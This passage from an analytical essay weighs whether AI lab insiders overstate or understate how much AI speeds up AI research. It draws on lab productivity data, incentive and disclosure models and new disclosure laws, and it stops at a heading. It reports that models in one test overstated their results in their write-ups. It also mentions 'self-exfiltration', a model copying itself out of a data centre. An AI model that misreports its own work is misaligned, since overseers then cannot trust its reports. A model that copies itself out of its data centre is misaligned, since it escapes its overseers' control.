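Anthropic published a longer record of its engineers' output in *When AI Builds Itself*, which reports that the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy. It rose faster in 2026 as models began to work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

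This record has advantages over a survey. It does not rely on engineers remembering how they worked two years ago. Output was flat for four years before it rose, so it was probably not already climbing for some other reason. The curve also bends at the times when engineers changed how they used Claude. Anthropic stated that it does not reward people for lines of code, so engineers had little incentive to inflate the count.

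But the company said the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A model may write 300 lines where a careful engineer would write 100. The line count is therefore not a test of Kwa's assumption about what such code is worth.

Google DeepMind's report is a reason not to infer too much from the share of code that AI writes. AI writes most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but only Anthropic appears to have sped up. An outsider who learns that AI writes 80% or 90% of a lab's code knows something about how the staff work but very little about how quickly the lab's models are improving.

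### A research problem the models had not seen

Epoch AI tried to measure directly whether models can do the inventive part of AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026, it asked two public models to devise a training method as good as a recent human-invented one that they had never seen. Neither model succeeded, although they could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

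These results don't contradict METR's. Epoch AI left the models to work alone, while Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, notice when an approach is failing and discard bad ideas. A model that invents almost nothing can still save a researcher the day or two it used to take to implement each experiment. The test also fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. And it counts against the strongest beliefs some staff held about Mythos Preview in its first weeks, when they credited it with research contributions that turned out to depend on people.

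Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. This is a particular danger for insiders, who read many such reports every day and can't repeat every experiment. A researcher who trusts the write-ups will overrate the model, and using it for longer won't help unless the researcher checks some of the work.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better, though neither fully solved the problem. Both already knew about the human method, so it is unclear how well they would have done without it. Anyone outside a lab who repeats the test will face the same difficulty, because a published method soon ends up in training data. The labs, however, have unpublished methods of their own. A lab could remove all trace of one from a model's training data, ask the model to find it, and compare the result with what its researchers achieved.

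## Why might insiders overstate the effects?

METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic's staff were right to think AI was speeding up their research a good deal. But outsiders can rarely check an insider's claim so thoroughly, and many claims about transformative impact are about the future, so nobody has the data to check them yet. For those claims, it matters whether insiders have reasons to exaggerate.

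An insider can overstate the effects of AI by lying or by making an honest mistake. A chief executive who privately expects AI to double the pace of research, but tells investors to expect a tenfold increase, is lying. An engineer who sincerely expects a tenfold increase may be wrong, perhaps because of what their colleagues believe. The threat of a lawsuit may deter the executive from lying, but it won't correct the engineer's mistake, because the engineer believes the claim is true.

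### What each motive would lead people to say

Many employees own shares in their company, so they gain from claims that it is ahead and will keep growing, especially just before they can sell. They gain less from the claim that AI in general will change the world, since rivals may collect the profits. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November 2026 and that its staff could sell 10% of theirs that day. Anthropic also had a reason to direct investors' attention to future models, because its quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144% to 47%.

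A company raising money has an incentive to make claims about models that don't exist yet, because investors are paying for computing power it will use years later. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the week before it filed draft papers on 1 June for its stock market listing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The listing raised a record $81.3 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", or having AI develop its own successors. Investors would back that plan only if they believed that AI could soon take over much of AI research, so the company has an interest in saying that it can.

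A salesperson has more reason to exaggerate what the current model can do than what a future one will do. A staff survey showing a fourfold productivity gain would help sell the current model, but talk of a far better model in three months might not, because some customers would wait for it.

Recruiters benefit from a sense of urgency. A researcher choosing between a university and a lab is more likely to pick the lab if they expect the decisive work to happen there within a few years. Hints about unreleased models help create that expectation, and candidates can't check them before they sign.

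A company that wants strict regulation has a reason to describe the danger as severe and close. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors and urged other companies to help create what the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called a multilateral regime of AI arms control. We can't infer Anthropic's motive from this request alone. As the market leader, it might want rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but someone who sincerely feared the technology would ask for the same rules.

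These motives can lead a company to tell different audiences different things. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's filing emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the danger, as one would expect in a document for investors. In a safety report, a company may instead want its model to look weak. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, gave an example from a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, but its testing may well have missed much of what the model could do.

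### What a biased speaker can still convey

It can be a mistake for outsiders to ignore insiders, even when they know that insiders exaggerate. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed why in 1982 with a model of cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check at the time.

Suppose the true impact of AI is a number between 0 and 1. An insider knows the number, while an outsider knows only that every value is equally likely. The outsider wants to believe the true number, but the insider wants the outsider to believe a number 0.1 higher. Each knows what the other wants.

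Exact numbers are useless here. If the outsider believed them, the insider would add 0.1 to the truth. The outsider would learn to subtract 0.1, so the insider would start adding 0.2, and so on without end.

But the insider can still choose honestly between two vague messages, "small" for anything below 0.3 and "large" for anything above it. The outsider's best guess is the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "small" and 0.65 for "large". If the truth is 0.2, the insider wants the outsider to believe 0.3. The guess after "small" is 0.15 too low and the guess after "large" is 0.35 too high, so the insider admits that the impact is small. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the insider wants the outsider to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both guesses, so the two messages are equally good. The insider prefers "small" below 0.3 and "large" above it, and so never gains by using the wrong word.

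For a bias of b, the dividing line between the two messages is at

1/2 − 2b.

A bias of 0.1 puts the line at 0.3. At a bias of 0.25 the line reaches zero, so the insider would say "large" whatever the truth was, and the outsider would learn nothing. With a smaller bias, the two can use more messages:

| Insider's bias | Most messages that can work | Outsider's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.05 |
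| 0.05 | 3 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.25 |

So an insider with a bias of 0.1 can still reduce the outsider's average error from 0.25 to about 0.15. These are best-case results, because the outsider can always ignore the insider, who then has no reason to say anything useful.

Under the model, an insider's broad claim is more credible than the exact figure. If lab staff report that AI speeds up their work fourfold, an outsider might conclude that the effect is large without putting any weight on the number four. In the model, "small" is also the more informative message, because it narrows the truth to a range of 0.3, while "large" leaves a range of 0.7. In February 2026, Dario Amodei put the total speedup at only 15–20%, a low estimate that his company had little commercial reason to encourage.

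Real outsiders are worse off than the one in the model because they don't know how biased an insider is. The model also assumes that the insider knows the true impact, which real insiders don't, so it doesn't account for insiders who are sincerely mistaken.

### How sincere insiders can be wrong

A lab's staff may expect more from AI than outsiders do because of who applies for the jobs. Suppose half of all AI researchers expect explosive progress, and these believers are three times as likely as the others to join a lab. Three quarters of the lab's researchers will then be believers, even if none of them has learned anything there. Believers may also stay longer, which would raise the share further.

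People who work together influence each other's opinions. If a hundred employees form a view by talking to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached that view separately. Anthropic's Slack polls may have this problem, because colleagues can normally see one another's emoji reactions, so anyone who voted late could have known the popular answer.

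People also want their work to matter. An engineer who works long hours on a model, or who left an academic career to work on it, would probably rather believe it will transform medicine than slightly improve office software. Safety researchers at a lab have a similar reason to believe the stakes are high, since high stakes help justify working there.

Insiders can overstate the effects without lying, and long experience with the models won't necessarily correct the error. Experience corrects beliefs about things an engineer can observe, such as whether a model fixes a bug, but it gives little feedback about the economy ten years from now.

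### Why lab researchers and academics disagree

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 in which insiders and outsiders gave their own explanations of the split. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The main topic was whether AI that does AI research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

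Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while several academics thought major obstacles remained. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, partly because even people can't tell in advance which ideas will be groundbreaking.

The two groups' views overlapped, however. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a lab scientist expected gradual change instead of a sudden explosion. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, so at least seven of the doubters were not academics. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way.

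The sample is small and not random. The researchers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One person identified the themes in the transcripts, and no second reader checked them. The researchers had Claude sort the participants' answers for the charts that compare the groups. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people disagree than of how many do.

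Participants offered three explanations. The first was that insiders know more. A former lab researcher said they had seen first-hand how fast things had moved, and had watched argument after argument against further progress turn out to be false. The second was selection, since lab researchers themselves said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. The third was financial interest. Sceptics pointed out that labs have an incentive to overpromise because they answer to investors. A startup founder said that labs had to raise another $20 billion every year, and that the key was to manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue.

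Academics face pressures too. One professor said that scepticism is part of academic culture, and that people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. A PhD student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab scientist thought that academics feared for their funding. If such pressure keeps academics from taking the idea seriously, their scepticism is no more neutral than the labs' enthusiasm. Part of the gap between the two groups could then come from academics understating what they expect.

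Each explanation predicts something different about how people's views change:

| Observation | Knowledge | Selection | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' views just before joining a lab | Like other academics' | Already like lab staff's | Like other academics' |
| Their views after leaving and selling their shares | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged | Closer to academics' |
| Sceptical academics' views after seeing a lab's internal data | Closer to lab staff's | Mostly unchanged | Mostly unchanged |

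To test these predictions, someone would have to question researchers when they receive a job offer and again a year or two later. People who turned the offer down would make a good comparison group, since they presumably held similar views at the start. Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe anyone changing their mind.

The four former lab researchers interviewed had mixed views. This fits the explanation that financial interest leads insiders to overstate the effects, but it fits other explanations too. Those who left may have been doubters all along, or their knowledge may have gone out of date, and some may still have owned shares. The interviews were anonymous, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, because a lab scientist could hardly raise the share price by misleading an interviewer who would never print their name. But money may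 still have shaped what the scientist sincerely believed.

The best evidence for the knowledge explanation came a year later, when Anthropic's data surprised METR's team and METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts. But METR and the AI Futures Project already took the possibility of very fast AI progress seriously, and the evidence would be stronger if the same data had persuaded academics who did not take it seriously.

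Differences in knowledge probably explain a good part of the disagreement over how fast the labs are moving now. They explain less of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion, which no lab had observed in 2025. The former lab researcher's argument relied mostly on the record of past predictions, much of which academics could have followed from published models. In views about an intelligence explosion, selection in who works at the labs seems likely to matter more than lab staff may think, and secret evidence less.

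### Are company releases advertising?

*Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI write, makes the bluntest case that financial interest leads insiders to overstate the effects. It argues that every release involves billions of dollars of spending and possible investment, so readers should treat the accompanying documents as advertising. It also suggests that Anthropic may have announced Claude Mythos Preview, without releasing it, to create excitement about an unfinished model before the stock listing.

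The critic's best example is a podcaster who repeated Anthropic's finding that Mythos could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model. But Anthropic had tested Mythos on a copy of the browser's code without some of its critical defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers had since fixed. Without those two bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

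Anthropic had reported the 4.4% itself, so a careful reader of its documents would not have been misled. This fits a pattern that the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan described in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), where he found that headline claims were often misleading but specific claims about test results were almost always correct. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, for instance, it reported a score of 88.7% on a general knowledge test. GPT-4o had reasoned step by step, but the models it was compared with had not. Tested the same way as those models, it scored 87.2%. OpenAI mentioned its method in the caption, but readers could easily miss that the comparison was uneven. Chan added that such exaggeration need not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

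A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't show that a claim is false. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and some drugs do work. Critics of the labs can have motives too. The post cited a security company, AISLE, whose researchers had found many of the same bugs with much smaller models. One commenter replied that AISLE was hardly independent, because it sells the software built around models and benefits if the models themselves matter less. Another defended AISLE, which had been finding bugs in well-checked software for months.

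Some commenters also doubted that a company would advertise by warning people about its product, since businesses don't usually want to buy something its maker calls extremely dangerous. Anthropic had even admitted to accidentally training a model in a way that could affect the reasoning it writes down, a mistake outsiders would have struggled to discover. Others answered that calling a product dangerous can help sell it. One pointed out that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and another thought companies were scaring people into buying subscriptions.

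Each side is right about some warnings. A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release may benefit even if it frightens people, because the warning signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful. A company that admits it made a mistake in training gets no such benefit. The employees who told Axios that their companies should stop training new models were also arguing against their own financial interest, at least if they owned shares.

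Insiders also have less reason to overstate a claim if outsiders can soon catch a false one. Anthropic said that Mythos had found serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. One commenter noted that the company seemed to have published cryptographic commitments to the details it had not yet released. These are digital fingerprints of documents, which let anyone later confirm that the company did not write the documents after the fact. The commenter wrote that inventing the bugs would have been a strange marketing ploy because people would have found out very quickly.

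### What Anthropic told the stock market

Anthropic takes on more legal risk with its statements to investors than with a blog post. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a listing can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in its filings for that listing, generally without having to prove that it meant to mislead them. No similar rule covers an engineer who posts on social media that the next model will change everything.

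*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filing. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold in its safety policy. On 10 November, it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

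The day before that last version, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so any judgment about the threshold is partly a forecast. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

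Januschewsky (2026), a communications consultant, argues in *Anthropic RSI-Warnung* that the company was both boasting and confessing, since a prospectus is both a legal disclosure and a sales document. Anthropic devoted 90 pages of the filing to risks, including a possible "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). But investors who accept the plan to close the loop could read a warning about acceleration as good news. The shares rose on their first day of trading, nine days after Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so the announcement evidently did not frighten investors much.

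The admission that Anthropic missed an earlier acceleration is harder to explain as promotion, because it makes the company look less in control of its research and weakens the claim that insiders can see what is happening before anyone else.

The threat of lawsuits makes some sentences in a filing more reliable than others. Investors mostly sue when a company has hidden a risk or promised too much, and seldom because it warned of something that never happened, so lawyers have good reason to include any risk that might be real. "May imminently meet" is a cautious phrase of this kind, and would not have been false if Anthropic had never reached the threshold.

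The statement of 10 November is stronger evidence, because Anthropic made a factual claim about its own judgement. If its executives privately thought the company was nowhere near the threshold, internal documents could prove it in court. Investors would find it much harder to show that the forecast behind the judgement was wrong, especially since Anthropic hasn't published it. The law therefore gives outsiders good reason to think Anthropic believes its statement, but it doesn't rule out that the executives sincerely overestimate their own models.

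## Why might insiders understate the effects or stay silent?

Fast research may please investors, but it can also bring a company extra duties and unwelcome attention. Insiders therefore face some pressure to say less than they believe, and an outsider who discounts everything a lab says as salesmanship may discount too much.

### What a company can lose by looking fast

Under safety policies, certain findings trigger costly steps, such as tighter security or a delayed release. A company whose estimate falls just below a threshold can put off those steps, so its staff have a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible estimates. In August, Anthropic publicly put its speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. Plausible estimates at the time lay on both sides of the threshold, so the choice of method could determine which side the company reported.

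*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes other drawbacks of openness. A company may attract regulators' attention by revealing how long its models work without supervision, or embarrass itself by publishing tests of its safeguards. The paper also repeats METR's concern that a company may examine itself less closely if it has to publish what it finds. Its staff could then miss problems and honestly say they know of none.

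Insiders who predict large job losses risk a political backlash. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft later predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, points out that such statements may help justify the companies' valuations but also feed a backlash. In an NBC News poll, 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. In April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called some of the talk about AI "not necessarily responsible" and asked the industry to explain the benefits better.

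Lehane may be right that some of the forecasts were too extreme. But when a senior executive asks for better news, people with a gloomy forecast have a reason to keep it to themselves, whether or not it is accurate.

Secrecy towards rivals doesn't bias what outsiders hear in one direction, because a company may want to hide a failure as much as a success. Stix and colleagues expect companies to become less open as they automate their research, since whoever is ahead can use the lead to get further ahead. Charnock and colleagues say that if a company revealed it had moved a lot of computing power to internal work, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. So outsiders can't infer that an unreleased model is impressive just because an engineer won't discuss it.

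### One company, two audiences

A company can give investors and regulators different impressions of its progress without lying to either. Suppose AI has made its research 1.8 times as fast, and the company expects that figure to reach three within a year. It can write in a prospectus that it expects AI to triple the pace of its research, and in a safety report that its current models remain below the danger threshold of two. Both statements are true, but someone who reads only the prospectus will think the company is faster than it is, while the safety report alone won't tell a reader that the company expects to pass the threshold within a year.

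Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 and its statement to investors the next day differed in a similar way. Anyone could compare them because both were public, but outsiders can't do this when a company reports to a regulator in confidence.

### Contracts that forbade criticism

Some employees have had a financial reason to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI told some departing staff that they had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). Those who signed could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

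After Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it unless it was mutual. Altman wrote that he had not known about the equity provision and should have.

Before then, if a researcher left OpenAI and never criticised it, an outsider could easily have concluded that the researcher had no serious complaint. The secrecy clause stopped people from learning why that conclusion was unreliable. A former employee who thought OpenAI was exaggerating its progress had as much reason to keep quiet as one who thought it was hiding a danger, so the contracts did not necessarily make AI look less powerful.

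On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do and how dangerous they were, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They said confidentiality agreements stopped staff from raising concerns outside the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, they added, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

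They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people had earned.
2. Staff would have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. Staff could criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

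The named signatories had little to gain financially from the letter, and some risked their careers in the industry, so they were probably sincere. But they gave no figures for what unreleased models could do or how much those models sped up research. Readers learned that contracts were keeping information from the public, but not whether that information would have made AI's effects look larger or smaller.

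Even without such a contract, employees of a large company usually need permission to give interviews, and someone who causes an embarrassing headline may not get permission again. They can avoid certain subjects without lying, or use dry terms such as "self-exfiltration" for a model copying itself out of a data centre. Listeners who assume these employees are saying everything they think will probably believe they are calmer than they are.

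### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs (summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025). Tom Cunningham, an economist on the company's research team, had left in September. According to WIRED's sources, he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member also left. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the team's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Lehane. Lehane was responsible for OpenAI's public image and would later ask the industry to soften its language.

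OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff he did not want to avoid hard subjects. But he said people expected OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was putting AI into the world as well as studying it. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits.

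Kwon's message fits either side's account. He may have meant that OpenAI should propose solutions when it publishes bad news, or that it should hold bad news back until it has solutions. Most of WIRED's sources were anonymous, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a particular finding that OpenAI refused to publish. The departures are reasonable evidence that OpenAI's published work tended to report good news, such as the team's estimate that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, but outsiders can't infer from them how bad the unpublished results were or whether there were many.

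Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, wrote when he left in October 2024 that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important, because the company had become so prominent and people reviewed its output from so many angles. If so, research can go unpublished without anyone deciding to hide it, because each reviewer removes only what worries them.

Companies respond to these pressures differently. As eWeek notes, Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When outsiders compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements about jobs, the differences they see may therefore reflect the companies' publicity strategies as much as their forecasts.

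In June 2026, OpenAI announced an Economic Research Exchange, in which selected outside researchers use its tools and data to study AI's effects on workers and companies (OpenAI, 2026). Their work could produce findings that no outsider could reach alone. But OpenAI chooses the projects, partly for their fit with its priorities, and its own economists collaborate on them, so the programme only partly addresses Cunningham's complaint.

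### Insiders who sincerely expect too little

Some insiders may understate AI's effects because they underestimate them. Leo Gao, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, argues that typical lab staff often predict too little progress in capabilities and too few alarming alignment failures, in which a model pursues something its makers did not intend. He thinks they trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments. That habit helps engineers find out what today's model can do, but engineers who believe in a new ability only after seeing it will not predict it.

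Gao also thinks lab staff overrate the knowledge inside labs and underrate work done elsewhere. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, similarly warned Henry Kissinger that people with new access to government secrets soon stop listening to anyone who lacks it, and need two or three years to discover how much the secrets leave out. Many lab employees have been in their jobs for less time than that. An engineer with this attitude might ignore an economist's point about how hospitals buy software because the economist has never used the latest model.

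Gao's claim rests on his impressions, not a count of forecasts. One person who replied to him pointed out that many outsiders have underestimated progress too, and Gao thinks that AI safety circles outside the labs have distorted views in roughly the opposite direction. His claim is compatible with the surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported implausibly large gains, since a person can overestimate how much time today's model saves and still underestimate next year's model.

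Insiders also get used to each model as it develops. Suppose a company produces a new internal version every week for 12 weeks, each 5% better than the last by some measure. The staff see 12 small improvements, while a customer who waits for the release sees a single gain of about 80% and may be much more impressed by the same model.

OpenAI's staff seem to have underestimated how much ChatGPT would surprise the public. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on it, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that "we forget how surprising [the models] can be for the outside world sometimes". Some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, but a million people used it within five days.

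The bets were about popularity, so they show that staff misjudged how other people would respond to the model, which matters a great deal for its economic effect. They don't show that staff misjudged what the model could do. Familiarity can also make judgement more accurate by cooling the excitement that led some of Anthropic's staff to overrate Mythos Preview in its first weeks. It is unclear whether people then settle on a realistic view or become too hard to impress.

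### When silence gives a company away

Outsiders might try to learn from a company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this could work. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Duke University, gives two conditions for their result: disclosure is free, and everyone knows that the company has the information. The company must also be able to prove what it discloses.

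Suppose a lab's research acceleration is 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability. The lab knows the figure and can prove it to a regulator. It wants to look slow, because the regulator will impose stricter rules on a faster lab.

If no lab discloses anything, the regulator assumes the average, which is 2. A lab at 1 would do better by proving its figure, so it does. The regulator then knows that any silent lab is at 2 or 3, and assumes 2.5. Now a lab at 2 gains by proving its figure too. Only a lab at 3 has nothing to gain, so the regulator can treat silence as proof of the highest acceleration. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the regulator learns every lab's figure without a law requiring disclosure.

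### Why labs can stay silent anyway

Disclosure can harm a lab by helping its rivals. Suppose this harm is as bad for the lab as having the regulator believe its acceleration is 0.8 higher. After a lab with an acceleration of 1 has disclosed, a lab at 2 can disclose and end up as badly off as if the regulator believed it was at 2.8, or stay silent and have the regulator assume 2.5. It prefers silence, so the regulator can no longer tell whether a silent lab is at 2 or 3.

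A small cost would not cause this. At a cost of 0.3, the lab at 2 would still disclose, because 2.3 is better for it than 2.5. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the general point that costs prevent unravelling only if they outweigh the benefit of speaking. Even at a cost of 0.8, the lab at 2 could disclose if the regulator firmly assumed that every silent lab was at 3. At a cost above 1.5, no lab would disclose.

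Outsiders also don't know what the lab knows. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits the economist Ronald Dye with showing, in 1985, that unravelling can fail when silence might mean ignorance. Suppose disclosure is free again, but there is an even chance that a lab has never measured its acceleration. Labs that know they are at 1 or 2 will prove it. Of the silent labs, three quarters have no figure and one quarter know that they are at 3. The regulator's best estimate for a silent lab is

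3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 2.25.

A lab at 3 therefore looks much slower than it is. It could believably claim not to have known, since Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A lab could also avoid measuring its acceleration so that it would have nothing to disclose.

The third difficulty is that a lab wants to look fast to investors and slow to regulators. Investors who pay for fast research would take silence to mean that acceleration was only 1, while a regulator would take it to mean 3, so they wouldn't assume the same worst case. If the lab gained as much from investors' belief in its speed as it lost from the regulator's, it would have no reason to prove any figure publicly.

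A lab may also not know whether investors or regulators will matter more next year, for example because an election is coming. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) concerns companies that are unsure what their audience wants. A lab that proves it is at 3 gains a lot if investors matter more and loses a lot if regulators do. Staying silent avoids both extremes, which a cautious executive may prefer.

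A lab also can't easily prove its figure. After 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, METR still wouldn't have been surprised if the true acceleration was 1.3x or 3x. So a lab's silence doesn't show that it has something to hide. Silence is more informative when the question is narrow, the lab has surely measured the answer, and rivals would learn little from it. One such question is whether staff already use a model more capable than any on sale.

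### What the disclosure laws bring out

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed that December and takes effect in January 2027. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared what the two laws require of large frontier developers, as the laws stood in January 2026:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
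| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who deal with critical safety risks | None |

Both laws also set a deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The quarterly summaries address silence about internal models most directly, but they go to officials and not the public. They give the company's conclusions about catastrophic risk without the test data behind them, and neither law provides for an independent check. A lab that had doubled its pace of research could report, perhaps correctly, that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and the regulator might not learn that research had sped up.

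Companies also keep much discretion. They must review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. They decide when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. They have to publish a report on a new model only when they release it to others, so a model used only inside the company may never get one. Officials will learn from New York's register which companies develop frontier models, but not which unreleased models those companies have.

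SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel through which staff can report concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. This meets part of what the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted. But the protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a tester who finds that a model can help build a weapon, but probably not an economist with an unpublished estimate of job losses or an engineer who has only noticed that research is going twice as fast.

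Whistleblowing is also a poor source of routine information. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators may hear about a failure without knowing what normal operation looked like before it. Staff who think their company exaggerates its progress have no danger to report, so most who come forward will fear that AI is more powerful or less safe than the company admits. Whistleblower protection can therefore correct some understatement, but it won't do much to correct exaggeration.

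Charnock and colleagues' April 2026 proposal would reveal more about the models themselves. Every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly, companies would report what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. They would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside bodies.

Several of the proposed disclosures would help outsiders judge whether research is speeding up. A company would report its internal models' scores on tests of AI research, the share of its internal computing that goes to those models, and whether models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days. If that period grew from minutes to days within a year, outsiders would have good evidence that the work had changed, although they still wouldn't know how much faster research was going.

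But Charnock and colleagues would put four other items first: the behaviour the company monitors and how it would respond, the broad differences in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They chose these partly because disclosing them would burden companies little. Of the four, only the comparison of internal and public models would directly help someone estimate how far ahead insiders are. The test scores and computing shares would reveal more about speed, but rivals could use them too.

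Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate what its models do if nobody can check, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can later count against the company. Such a record should discourage false statements more than selective ones. It would not have deterred Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", which was defensible but left readers with the wrong impression. An outside body with access to the models can catch such omissions. Since Charnock and colleagues submitted their proposal, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks from internal use.

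## Whose past judgements have held up?

After a year or two, comparing insiders' forecasts with events should show whether they exaggerated or held back. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, expected far too little progress, and so did the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, though Todd thinks only slightly.

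### Eighteen months of forecasts

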